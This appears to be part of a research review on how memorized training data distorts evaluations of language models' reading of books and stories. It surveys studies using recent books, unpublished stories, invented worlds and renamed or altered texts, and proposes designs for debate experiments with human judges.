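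The final test did need people who had read the books. Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Reading a book took more than 12 hours on average and writing the summary more than an hour, so the reading and writing alone took over 1,000 hours.

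The readers agreed nearly 80% of the time about which model summaries were better. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The readers had written their own summaries first, which may have led them to prefer model summaries that resembled theirs. Some researchers think translation raters are biased in a similar way when they see a reference translation.

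Wu, Lowe and Leike explain in a footnote that the sample summaries in OpenAI's announcement were of public-domain books in GPT-3's training data, and that the paper used unseen books to control for this.

### Raters who never read the book

Chang, Goyal and colleagues asked only whether summaries were coherent, so raters did not need to read the books. They bought 100 books published the previous year, averaging 190,000 tokens, and had GPT-4 summarize each in two ways. Four experienced proofreaders, who did not see the books, marked every passage in the summaries that confused them and wrote down the question it raised, such as who a "mysterious man" was.

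Proofreaders produced 1,193 annotations in about 100 hours, at a cost of $3,000. Of these, 840 were on summaries that GPT-4 made by updating a single summary as it went through the book, and 353 were on summaries it made by merging summaries of separate parts. When the proofreaders checked one another's annotations, they agreed with 79.7%.

Raters can better judge whether a summary is clear if they haven't read the book. A rater who already knows the identity of a mysterious man in the story may not notice that the summary never gives it. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source in the first stage of their ratings for the same reason. But a clear, well-organized summary of events that aren't in the book would still get a perfect score. Chang, Goyal and colleagues did not assess faithfulness because the books were so long, so their method doesn't solve the problem of finding a rater who knows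 the book.

### People who had already read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness in *FABLES*, and they found the raters before choosing the books. They recruited 14 native English speakers who had read recent books for pleasure through the freelancing website Upwork, then bought electronic copies of 26 books from 2023 and 2024 that the raters had listed.

Five models summarized each book, and GPT-4 split the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave reasons, and quoted evidence from the book where possible. Judging all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and paid $200, for a total of $5,200. Paying people at the same hourly rate to read the books first would have roughly doubled the cost.

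Readers marked 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 79% for GPT-4, 78% for GPT-4 Turbo, 72% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 70% for Mixtral, an open-weight model. About half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning to refute.

Kim and colleagues also asked a model to judge 723 claims from seven of the books without seeing any of the text. They meant this as a lower bound for automatic rating, but it also tests whether the model already knew the books. The published scores imply that it accepted about 18% of the faithful claims and 20% of the unfaithful ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. It probably knew little about these books, although a cautious model might also reject claims it only partly remembers. Even when Claude 3 Opus could read the whole book, it caught only about 30 of the 69 unfaithful claims.

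For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) recruited readers in much the same way but had them write claims. They collected 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them from 2023 or 2024, at a cost of $3,330. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character. Other readers of six of the books checked 152 claims and agreed with 148 of the labels, so people who have read a novel for pleasure seem able to check claims about it reliably. With the whole book in its prompt, GPT-4o judged both claims in a pair correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

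People who chose a book for pleasure are still unusual raters, because they probably like the genre and may know the rest of the series. In FABLES, one summary said *Wildfire* was the first book in its series. The reader marked this claim as unfaithful because *Wildfire* is the second, but noted that the book itself doesn't say so. Someone who knew only that book would have had to mark the claim as unverifiable. Kim and colleagues found that 5.7% of the unfaithful claims they analyzed depended on outside information like this.

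### Authors judging summaries of their own stories

The writer of an unpublished story knows it thoroughly, and no model can have trained on it. In *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang et al., 2024), nine skilled writers supplied 25 stories that they had never put online. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized the stories, and each writer rated the summaries of their own. The researchers paid $50 per story. Rating took the writers 5 to 10 minutes per story, but it took the researchers 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first.

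They checked that the stories were unfamiliar by measuring perplexity, which shows how hard a text is for a model to predict. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 10 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 10. The smaller Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, a typical probability of 77%. Its perplexity on the unpublished stories ranged from 9.2 to 21.6, which corresponds to typical probabilities from about 11% down to 5%.

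The gap in perplexity shows that Llama 2 7B had not memorized the stories, but *Pride and Prejudice* is an extreme comparison. An obscure published story might also have had a high perplexity, even if it was in the training data. The researchers couldn't run the check on GPT-4 or Claude because their services didn't provide the necessary probabilities. The better guarantee is that the writers had kept the stories offline.

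Writers gave the top mark for faithfulness to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. When Claude rated the summaries, it gave the top mark to 85% of them.

Writers know what they meant as well as what they wrote, and the rating scale encouraged them to use that knowledge. A summary earned the top mark for analysis if it touched on themes "that you hoped to communicate as the writer". More than half of GPT-4's summaries earned that mark. But when the writers marked individual errors in the summaries, they found an average of 1.2 unsupported interpretations in those with the top mark. They may have been lenient about these errors because they recognized their intended theme.

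Authors can also be too strict. In one story, the author meant the line "The cold settled into me" to imply that the narrator died on a summit. The summary said the narrator had decided to stay there, which the author counted as an error. Another reader might have found the line ambiguous. A second rater who knew only the text could separate errors about the story from errors about the author's intentions, but would need an hour or more for each story.

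### Stories short enough to read on the spot

If a text is short enough, raters who know nothing about it can read it as part of the task. For *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) used 32 amateur stories from two Reddit forums, most of them less than a page long. They chose the stories for their obscurity rather than their date. The stories were public, so models could have trained on them, but probably nobody had summarized them.

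Three freelancers from Upwork, paid $100 each, checked 96 summaries sentence by sentence. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The research team then repeated the work in two other ways, although most researchers would have treated the first labels as correct. First, three of the team's members labeled every summary and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Then three new freelancers judged the summaries after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors.

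| Method | Summaries judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 64% |
| Researchers, after discussion | 55% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 32% |
| All three, after removing false alarms | 37.5% |

The first group had found only 35 of the 60 summaries that turned out to contain errors. Its members agreed so well partly because they had overlooked the same details. In one summary, a man rejects the main character and calls her a name, but in the story the man's husband calls her the name. The researchers also missed errors, including 11 of the 35 that the freelancers had found. GPT-4's suggestions helped people find the most errors but also led them to accept some that weren't real.

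The choice of raters mattered as much as the method. In a trial with simpler instructions, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, rated 97% of the summaries faithful, compared with 64% for Upwork freelancers and 45% for the researchers.

The FABLES percentages look too high, because one person judged all the summaries of a long book and could miss errors. Those readers had to explain their judgments and quote evidence, which may have made them more careful, so the size of the error is unknown. Missed errors could also distort comparisons between models. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues found that newer models' errors tended to be harder to detect. If raters miss more of a better model's errors, its lead over a weaker one will look larger than it is.

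### What a publication date does not rule out

A model's training data can contain a lot of information relevant to a book published after the model was trained. One of the 40 books Wu and colleagues used was *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy. A reader noticed that the model's summary mentioned characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. Here the model's prior knowledge caused an error, but if those characters had appeared in the prequel, it could have improved the summary without anyone noticing.

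Nonfiction has the same problem. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and all six were among the 11 whose model summaries had the highest average ratings. The best summary of one of them, Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*, mentions the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, all of which GPT-3 could have learned about from old news reports. Wu and colleagues think that fiction is harder to summarize, but prior knowledge may also have raised the nonfiction ratings. Both explanations could be true, and they can't be separated using the ratings alone.

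Even a novel with no prequel overlaps in content with other texts. Karpinska and colleagues measured accuracy across six commercial models at 56.4% on pairs of claims about historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction, such as fantasy. They suggest that models can use real-world knowledge to judge claims about realistic books. Length doesn't fully explain the pattern, because the historical novels were longer on average than the contemporary ones. But readers may also have written harder claims about some genres.

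A text may be older than its publication date. A novel can begin as chapters posted online or appear first in another language, and a new collection can reprint old stories. Reviews may also come out before the book. Chang, Goyal and colleagues searched for summaries of their 100 books and found only reviews, which they note usually avoid giving away the plot. They also concede that Claude 2 and Llama 2 might have been trained on some of the books.

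Raters who have already read a book are easiest to find if the book is a bestseller. But people also discuss bestsellers the most online, so those discussions are more likely to be in a model's training data. An obscure new novel would reduce this risk, but the researcher would probably have to pay someone to read it.

Any protection from using texts published after a model's training cutoff is also temporary, because later models may have been trained on them. Books published in 2020 were new to GPT-3 but are not new to models trained in 2026, and the FABLES books are no longer new either. Anyone who reuses these books should first test what the new model knows about them without the text.

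Publishing evaluation results can make new books familiar to models sooner. Kim and colleagues released all their summaries and annotations, including the quoted evidence. Wu and colleagues put the human-written summaries of their 40 test books on a public website. A later model could learn the plots from these files without training on the books themselves.

Karpinska and colleagues kept most of their claims private for this reason and because the books are under copyright. They planned to publish only the claims about classics and to keep adding new books to the private set. This protects the test, but other researchers get only claims about the books most likely to be in models' training data.

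Unpublished stories can also become known to models. To get the summaries, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues had to send the stories to the companies that ran the models. They asked the companies not to train on the stories, and the companies agreed, although they might keep the data for 30 to 90 days. Anyone who reuses the stories is relying on the companies to have kept that agreement.

### Old books compared with new ones

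The best way to measure the effect of memory would be to have the same people judge the same models' summaries of old and new books of similar difficulty. Existing comparisons are less direct and suggest very different effects.

The largest effect comes from questions about plots. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions from NarrativeQA, the older dataset about books and films, without the text or even a summary. Its scores matched or came very close to the best published results on every measure. A researcher who had also given GPT-3 the books could easily have concluded that it understood them.

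The models' prior knowledge of the books probably had little effect on the results of Karpinska and colleagues. Their main results include four classics that were most likely in the models' training data. If each classic had 15 pairs of claims, the average for a book, and GPT-4o judged all 60 correctly, its accuracy on the new books would still be about 51%, so the classics would have raised its overall score by no more than 5 points. Memory may help less with careful claims about details than with NarrativeQA's questions, which people wrote from Wikipedia summaries.

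A model also doesn't always use its prior knowledge. GPT-3 had surely seen *Pride and Prejudice* many times, yet the OpenAI model misread a scene in which a man asks for a character's hand in a dance. It was summarizing a short passage without the rest of the chapter, and it wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage".

Only some later projects have used recent books. For *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 new books with readers' ratings and reviews to test whether models can judge a book as readers do. Because a future model may train on those reviews, they also replaced the names of characters and places in their summaries of the books. That should help, but in the earlier experiment with film plots, GPT-4 still recognized more than half of the films after a similar change. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for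 Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) instead used 16 commercially published novels and listed each model's knowledge cutoff, so that others can check which books a model might have seen.

Others have gone back to older texts, which are free to share, whereas each research team has to buy its own copies of new books. *LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) corrected faulty questions in NarrativeQA but kept its old books. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries, using chapters from BookSum and 29 Chinese novels from the internet. It used language models to insert many of the errors. A model that can recall the novel could detect an inserted error without using the text it was given.

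*NexusSum* (2025) also kept BookSum and checked for contamination by comparing a model's summaries with the reference summaries. Only 2% of four-word sequences and 0.15% of eight-word sequences matched, and the paper concludes that contamination was negligible. The check makes it unlikely that the model was reciting the reference summaries, but a model that had learned the plot could pass by retelling it in new words. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) repeated its evaluation with newly written human summaries. This also addresses memorized reference summaries, but not a model's memory of the source.

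### New texts for debate experiments

New texts could also replace the QuALITY stories in hidden-passage experiments. The claim pairs from Karpinska and colleagues are nearly in the right form, since two debaters with access to the novel could each defend one claim before a judge who hasn't read it. Researchers would have to ask human judges whether they had read the novel, and measure a naive baseline.

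Unpublished stories would reduce the risk of prior knowledge, and their authors could write the questions and settle disputes about the answers. But 25 stories are too few. With one question per story and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error would be about 16 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 250 stories, which would cost around $12,500 at $50 each. Finding that many might be harder than paying for them. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues note that a writer has a limited number of good, finished, unpublished stories, and that few writers want to take part in a study that sends their work to AI companies.

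## Invented and altered texts

Recent and unpublished books are scarce, and each is new to models only until some developer trains on it. Researchers can instead write a new text or change a known one, so that nobody has seen the result before. Raters and models have no memory of an invented text to draw on. Where an altered text differs from the original, memory and reading lead to different answers, so an answer can show which one a rater or model relied on.

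### Invented articles

Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) built *RepLiQA* as a test that no model could have memorized. They hired a data company whose writers in India invented 17,954 documents on 17 topics, each about 1,000 words long. The documents include news stories, company policies and incident reports, and one describes a cyberattack on a fictional Greenfield University.

Other workers wrote five questions about each document, 89,770 in total. They saw only an automatic summary, so some of their questions had no answer in the full text. A third group answered from the document alone and copied out the paragraph that supported each answer. They marked about 20% of the questions as unanswerable, and these can be used to test whether a model correctly identifies questions that a text doesn't answer. A fourth group checked the results. Workers' pay for the writing, annotation and checking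 came to 620 rupees (roughly $7) per document.

Monteiro and colleagues compared models' scores on RepLiQA and TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions about real subjects that uses Wikipedia articles as sources. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that also appear in the model's answer. Without any document, GPT-4o's recall was 93% on TriviaQA and 9% on RepLiQA. With the document, it was 87% on TriviaQA and 61% on RepLiQA.

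The first gap mostly reflects knowledge, but the second is harder to interpret because the two sets differ in more than familiarity. Many RepLiQA answers are full sentences, so a short correct answer misses many of their words. Recall also rewards long answers. Without documents, GPT-3.5 scored 35% on RepLiQA, four times GPT-4o's score, though it can't have known more about invented events.

### Worlds generated on demand

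*PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) is a program that creates a new fictional world for each test. It randomly generates family trees and friendships, then gives each person a job, a hobby and a date of birth that fits the family tree. Templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." Gong and colleagues tried having a language model write the articles instead, but it introduced factual errors.

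The program builds questions by putting one relation inside another. A simple question asks for David's friend, and a longer one asks for the nephew of David's brother's friend. The program also translates each question into Prolog, a logic programming language, which works out every correct answer from the facts. The articles mention only close relations such as siblings and sons, so Prolog applies the rule that a nephew is a sibling's son.

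Generating a world of 100,000 people takes less than 6 minutes, and a world of a million takes less than 4 hours. Gong and colleagues tested models on worlds of 50 to 10,000 people, with 500 questions about each. Even with every article about a 50-person world in the prompt, the best of four models of the time scored only 52% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong answers.

PhantomWiki has no familiar version for comparison, so it can't show how much familiarity helps. Gong and colleagues also did not test whether the design resists memorization, leaving that to future work. The facts should be hard to memorize in advance, because each world is drawn at random from an enormous number of possibilities. But the templates stay the same, so a model trained on old worlds might get better at this type of question without having seen the new answers.

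### One world under two sets of names

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) produced two versions of every document, a familiar one with the real names of people, places and organizations, and an unfamiliar one with invented names. Mumbai becomes Crescendo, and the science fiction writer Robert Silverberg becomes Yardley Raleth Quor. The documents are 6,290 encyclopedia-style pages made from 161,000 facts in Wikidata, a public database.

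Each invented name has to suit the thing it names, such as a river, and related names have to change together. If Vancouver becomes Metronis, George Vancouver, whom the city was named after, becomes Altheon Metronis. Gu and colleagues also moved every date forward by 39 years, which preserves the order of events and the time between them.

Gu and colleagues had a language model write each page with the invented names first, then put in the real names. The model had no facts to recall about an invented name such as Crescendo, so it was less likely to add facts from memory. To test whether the invented names hid the real subjects, they told GPT-5-mini that a page described something real under a false name and asked what it was. They removed every page whose subject it identified. Two researchers then checked 798 facts against 28 of the pages and found no contradictions. Model fees for the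 whole dataset were $372.

Each of the 1,200 questions combines two to four facts from different pages. One question is where the head of a princess's family lives, so a model has to find out which family she belongs to, who heads it and where that person lives. The two versions of each question differ only in the names.

This table shows scores on familiar and invented material. The first row gives recall on TriviaQA and RepLiQA, and the others give F1 on the two versions of SynthWorlds. F1 here measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one.

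| Test and model | Familiar, no text | Invented, no text | Familiar, with text | Invented, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA and RepLiQA, GPT-4o | 93.0% | 8.6% | 86.8% | 60.9% |
| SynthWorlds, GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 0.2% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| SynthWorlds, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% | 80.3% |
| SynthWorlds, gpt-oss-120b | 21.6% | 1.8% | 73.6% | 82.8% |

Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as the score on the real version minus the score on the invented version. Without documents, the gap was about 20 points, and nearly all of it must come from recall, because scores on the invented version were close to zero.

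When the models had the relevant pages, the gap disappeared or reversed. Gu and colleagues suggest that what a model already knows about a real name can distract it from the page. In Monteiro and colleagues' comparison of TriviaQA and RepLiQA, however, models with the text available scored 26 points higher on the familiar material. SynthWorlds tests familiarity better because its questions are matched, so much of the 26 points probably comes from other differences between the two datasets.

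Familiarity helped again when the models had to find the pages themselves. After one search, GPT-5-mini scored 50% on the real version and 24% on the invented one, partly because the search software, which also used a language model, found fewer of the relevant pages in the invented version.

### Swapping names in known stories

Renaming the characters in an existing story takes much less work than inventing a world. The researcher lists every name and nickname, replaces each one consistently, and checks that the questions still have the same answers. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (2021) tested three types of language model on five datasets and found that the models consistently did worse after renaming.

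In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) used altered texts in six tasks based on television shows, films and novels. In one task, a model must identify the speaker in a scene without speaker labels. They replaced the characters' names with names from a different culture, so that Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory*, for example, became Jie Zhang. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 32.0%. Its scores on the other five tasks fell by 4 to 17 points.

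On the original scenes, GPT-4o was 17 points ahead of the next best model at identifying speakers. After renaming, all three models scored between 29% and 32%, so GPT-4o's lead had come almost entirely from knowing the shows.

To check that the tasks were still solvable, Jiang and Ferraro gave original and renamed versions to three graduate students, two of whom had never seen the show. Accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 points. The check was very small, but it suggests that the new names didn't make the scenes much harder to follow.

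Recent models still depend on names to some extent. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked models about veiled insults in the Chinese palace drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a newly pregnant rival on conceiving within days, when everyone knows the emperor has hardly visited her. On 508 questions, renaming the characters lowered Qwen3.8-Max's accuracy from 67.9% to 58.2%. But a small model that Kang and colleagues had trained on expert commentary about the same drama didn't get worse (63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones), so a model can learn from a story without becoming dependent on its names.

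The size of such a fall is only a rough measure of memory. It may underestimate memory, because Kang and colleagues kept the dialogue, and a model could recognize a famous line whoever speaks it. It may also overestimate memory, because changing a name can change other information, such as a character's likely nationality. A Chinese name in an American sitcom could confuse even a model that had never encountered the show.

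### Changing facts and rewording questions

Changing a fact tests memory more directly, because the remembered answer becomes wrong. But one change often requires others. Gong and colleagues give the example of moving Mozart's birth to 2025, which would also require editing Beethoven's article, since it might mention that the two could have met in 1787. They invented a world from scratch partly for this reason. A short story has fewer connections, but whoever changes a fact in it still has to work through all the consequences.

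Rewording a question without changing the source or the answer can expose a model that memorized a leaked test question. It is much less useful in hidden-passage experiments, where the main worry is that the judge already knows the story and can answer the new wording just as well.

Both kinds of change removed the benefit of contamination for the small models in Schaeffer and colleagues' math experiment. More capable models can lose accuracy too. Gong and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mirzadeh and colleagues in which leading models did significantly worse on school math problems after minor changes, some irrelevant to the answer.

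A model that can reason may be able to ignore its memory and follow the text, though perhaps not completely. One model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 10 points lower on the real version of SynthWorlds than on the invented one, even though the real pages agreed with what it knew. Text that contradicts a model's memory could plausibly cause more interference.

### A worked alteration

In O. Henry's "The Gift of the Magi", a poor couple, Della and Jim, want to buy each other Christmas presents. Della sells her long hair to buy a chain for Jim's gold watch. Jim has meanwhile sold the watch to buy combs for her hair.

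To make an altered version, an evaluator can rename the couple Marta and Tomas and change one event, so that Tomas pays for the combs by selling his overcoat and keeps the watch. Several other passages then have to change too. Tomas must come home without a coat, he can now use the chain, and the narrator can no longer say that both gave up their greatest treasures. The evaluator then asks how, according to the story, the husband paid for the combs.

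| Answer | With the original text | With the altered text |
|---|---|---|
| He sold his watch | Correct, from reading or recall | Wrong, suggests recall |
| He sold his overcoat | Wrong | Correct, suggests reading |
| He borrowed the money | Wrong | Wrong, a guess or misreading |
| He sold his books | Wrong | Wrong, a guess or misreading |

A correct answer about the original text could come from either reading or recall. Changing only the names doesn't solve this, because "He sold his watch" would still be correct and anyone who knows the story would recognize the combs. Changing an event does, because reading and recall then lead to different answers.

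One wrong answer is weak evidence of memory, because a careless reader who had never heard of the story might also assume that a poor man with a gold watch would sell it. The researcher therefore needs many such questions, and should also put them to people or models that don't know the originals. Suppose a model answers 100 of them and gets 80 right, picking the original story's answer 15 times and the other two wrong options 5 times in total. Those two options average two or three picks each, so about 12 of the 15 need another explanation. If readers who don't know the originals show no such preference, the explanation is probably memory.

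In a hidden-passage debate, the change would turn the judge's memory against the truth. One debater defends the overcoat and the other defends the watch. Let k be the share of questions on which the judge remembers the original and refuses to change their mind, and u the accuracy of debate on the rest. Then

accuracy with the original = k + (1 − k)u

accuracy with the altered version = (1 − k)u

and the difference between them is k. With k = 40% and u = 80%, the judge would score 88% on original stories and 48% on altered ones.

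Few judges would be that stubborn, because the honest debater can quote the sentence about the overcoat. A judge who remembers the watch might then accept that this version is different and answer correctly. A small difference could mean that the judge knew little, or that the judge knew a lot but trusted the quotations. Asking judges for an answer before the debate would help to distinguish these cases.

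### What new texts can still give away

An invented text can still be predictable. On a RepLiQA question about what the banshee is said to be an omen of, GPT-3.5 correctly answered "death" without the document. It could do so because the invented article repeated real folklore. Experimenters who use invented sources therefore still need a naive baseline, meaning answers given without the source.

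Text written by a language model may be especially predictable to related models, which have learned similar habits. This was not a problem for the questions about invented names in SynthWorlds, since GPT-5-mini wrote the pages and still scored only 0.2% without them. But if a model tends to end its mysteries in the same way, a related judge might pick the right ending from two options without remembering the story. A judge from an unrelated family of models should have less of this advantage, and comparing the two judges' naive baselines would show how large it is.

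Hiring human writers doesn't entirely prevent this. Monteiro and colleagues prohibited their writers from using language models, but some probably used a chatbot anyway. Twenty-five of the documents end with a note in square brackets saying, in effect, that the conclusion had been left out at the user's request, and about 130 others contain unfilled blanks such as "[Your Company]".

Models can also recognize familiar plots after the names are changed. GPT-4 did so for 57.5% of film plots in *Learning Personalized Alignment in Evaluating Open-ended Text Generation*. SynthWorlds required only that its disguises fool GPT-5-mini. Its page on Mumbai, renamed Crescendo, still describes a megacity and state capital that belonged to one country for less than seven years and later to another for almost nine decades, so a stronger model might recognize the city.

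Invented material can also be too easy or too dull for a debate. In PhantomWiki, a debater could prove who someone's nephew is by quoting a few sentences, leaving the opponent almost nothing to dispute. RepLiQA's annotators took each answer from a single paragraph, so one quotation could settle many of its questions. Neither set has many questions about why a character lied or what someone secretly felt. Altering a good story can also make it duller. For example, "The Gift of the Magi" would lose its irony if Jim kept the watch.

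Publication makes any fixed set less useful. To delay this, Monteiro and colleagues released RepLiQA in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025. They suggested subtracting a model's score on the newest part from its score on the first to estimate how much it had gained from leaked material. But all five parts are now public, so a recent model may have trained on every one. PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds avoid this problem because anyone can generate a new world.

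### A debate on familiar and unfamiliar stories

None of the papers on RepLiQA, PhantomWiki or SynthWorlds used human raters in an oversight experiment. People wrote or checked some of the material, but only models answered the questions. The closest equivalent with human raters is Recchia and colleagues' use of randomly generated Lojban sentences. SynthWorlds' matched approach could still be adapted to hidden-passage debates.

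Researchers would start with well-known stories and commission a new story to pair with each. The new story would need a different plot, not just renamed characters, and would have to be similar in length and complexity. It would also need a question of the same type, with an equally tempting wrong answer. Readers who know neither story would then answer both questions with full access to the texts. If one question proved harder, the researchers would revise or discard the pair.

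Each judge would see a debate about one story from each pair, chosen at random. Judges would give a probability for each answer before the debate. They would say after it whether they had recognized the story, since a quotation in the debate might have reminded them of it. Other judges would answer without a debate, as a naive baseline for both sets.

If nobody knows the new stories, accuracy on them is u, and accuracy on the familiar ones is k + (1 − k)u. The difference is

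familiar − unfamiliar = k(1 − u)

which is exactly the amount by which prior knowledge overstates the protocol's accuracy. If judges score 88% on familiar stories and 80% on unfamiliar ones, the overstatement is 8 points. Dividing it by the 20% of unfamiliar questions that judges got wrong puts k at 40%.

The naive baselines give a second estimate of k. If judges without a debate score 73% on familiar stories and 55% on unfamiliar ones, k is 18/45, or again 40%. The debates could give a higher estimate because quotations reminded judges of the story, or a lower one because dishonest debaters talked judges out of things they remembered.

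The difference would also include any effect of familiarity on the debaters. When Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to get from one page to another by following links, it succeeded 52% of the time with real names and 31% with invented ones, even though it could read the pages. A debater who has read essays about a famous story might likewise choose better quotations.

With human judges, researchers could control who knows which story. They could have one group read half of a set of new stories a month before the experiment and a second group read the other half. Both groups would then judge the same debates. Every story would be familiar to one group and new to the other, so neither the debaters nor the difficulty of the questions could explain a difference in accuracy. This would show how much knowing a story changes a judge's accuracy, but not how many ordinary raters already know the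 stories in existing experiments.

Researchers would need about 325 independent judgments of each kind of story to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 88% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether familiarity also hides part of debate's advantage over consultancy would take about 3,000 judgments in each of four conditions, if that advantage were 10 points on unfamiliar stories and 6 on familiar ones, as in the earlier example. Model judges could supply that many, but an experiment with people could probably measure only the overstatement.
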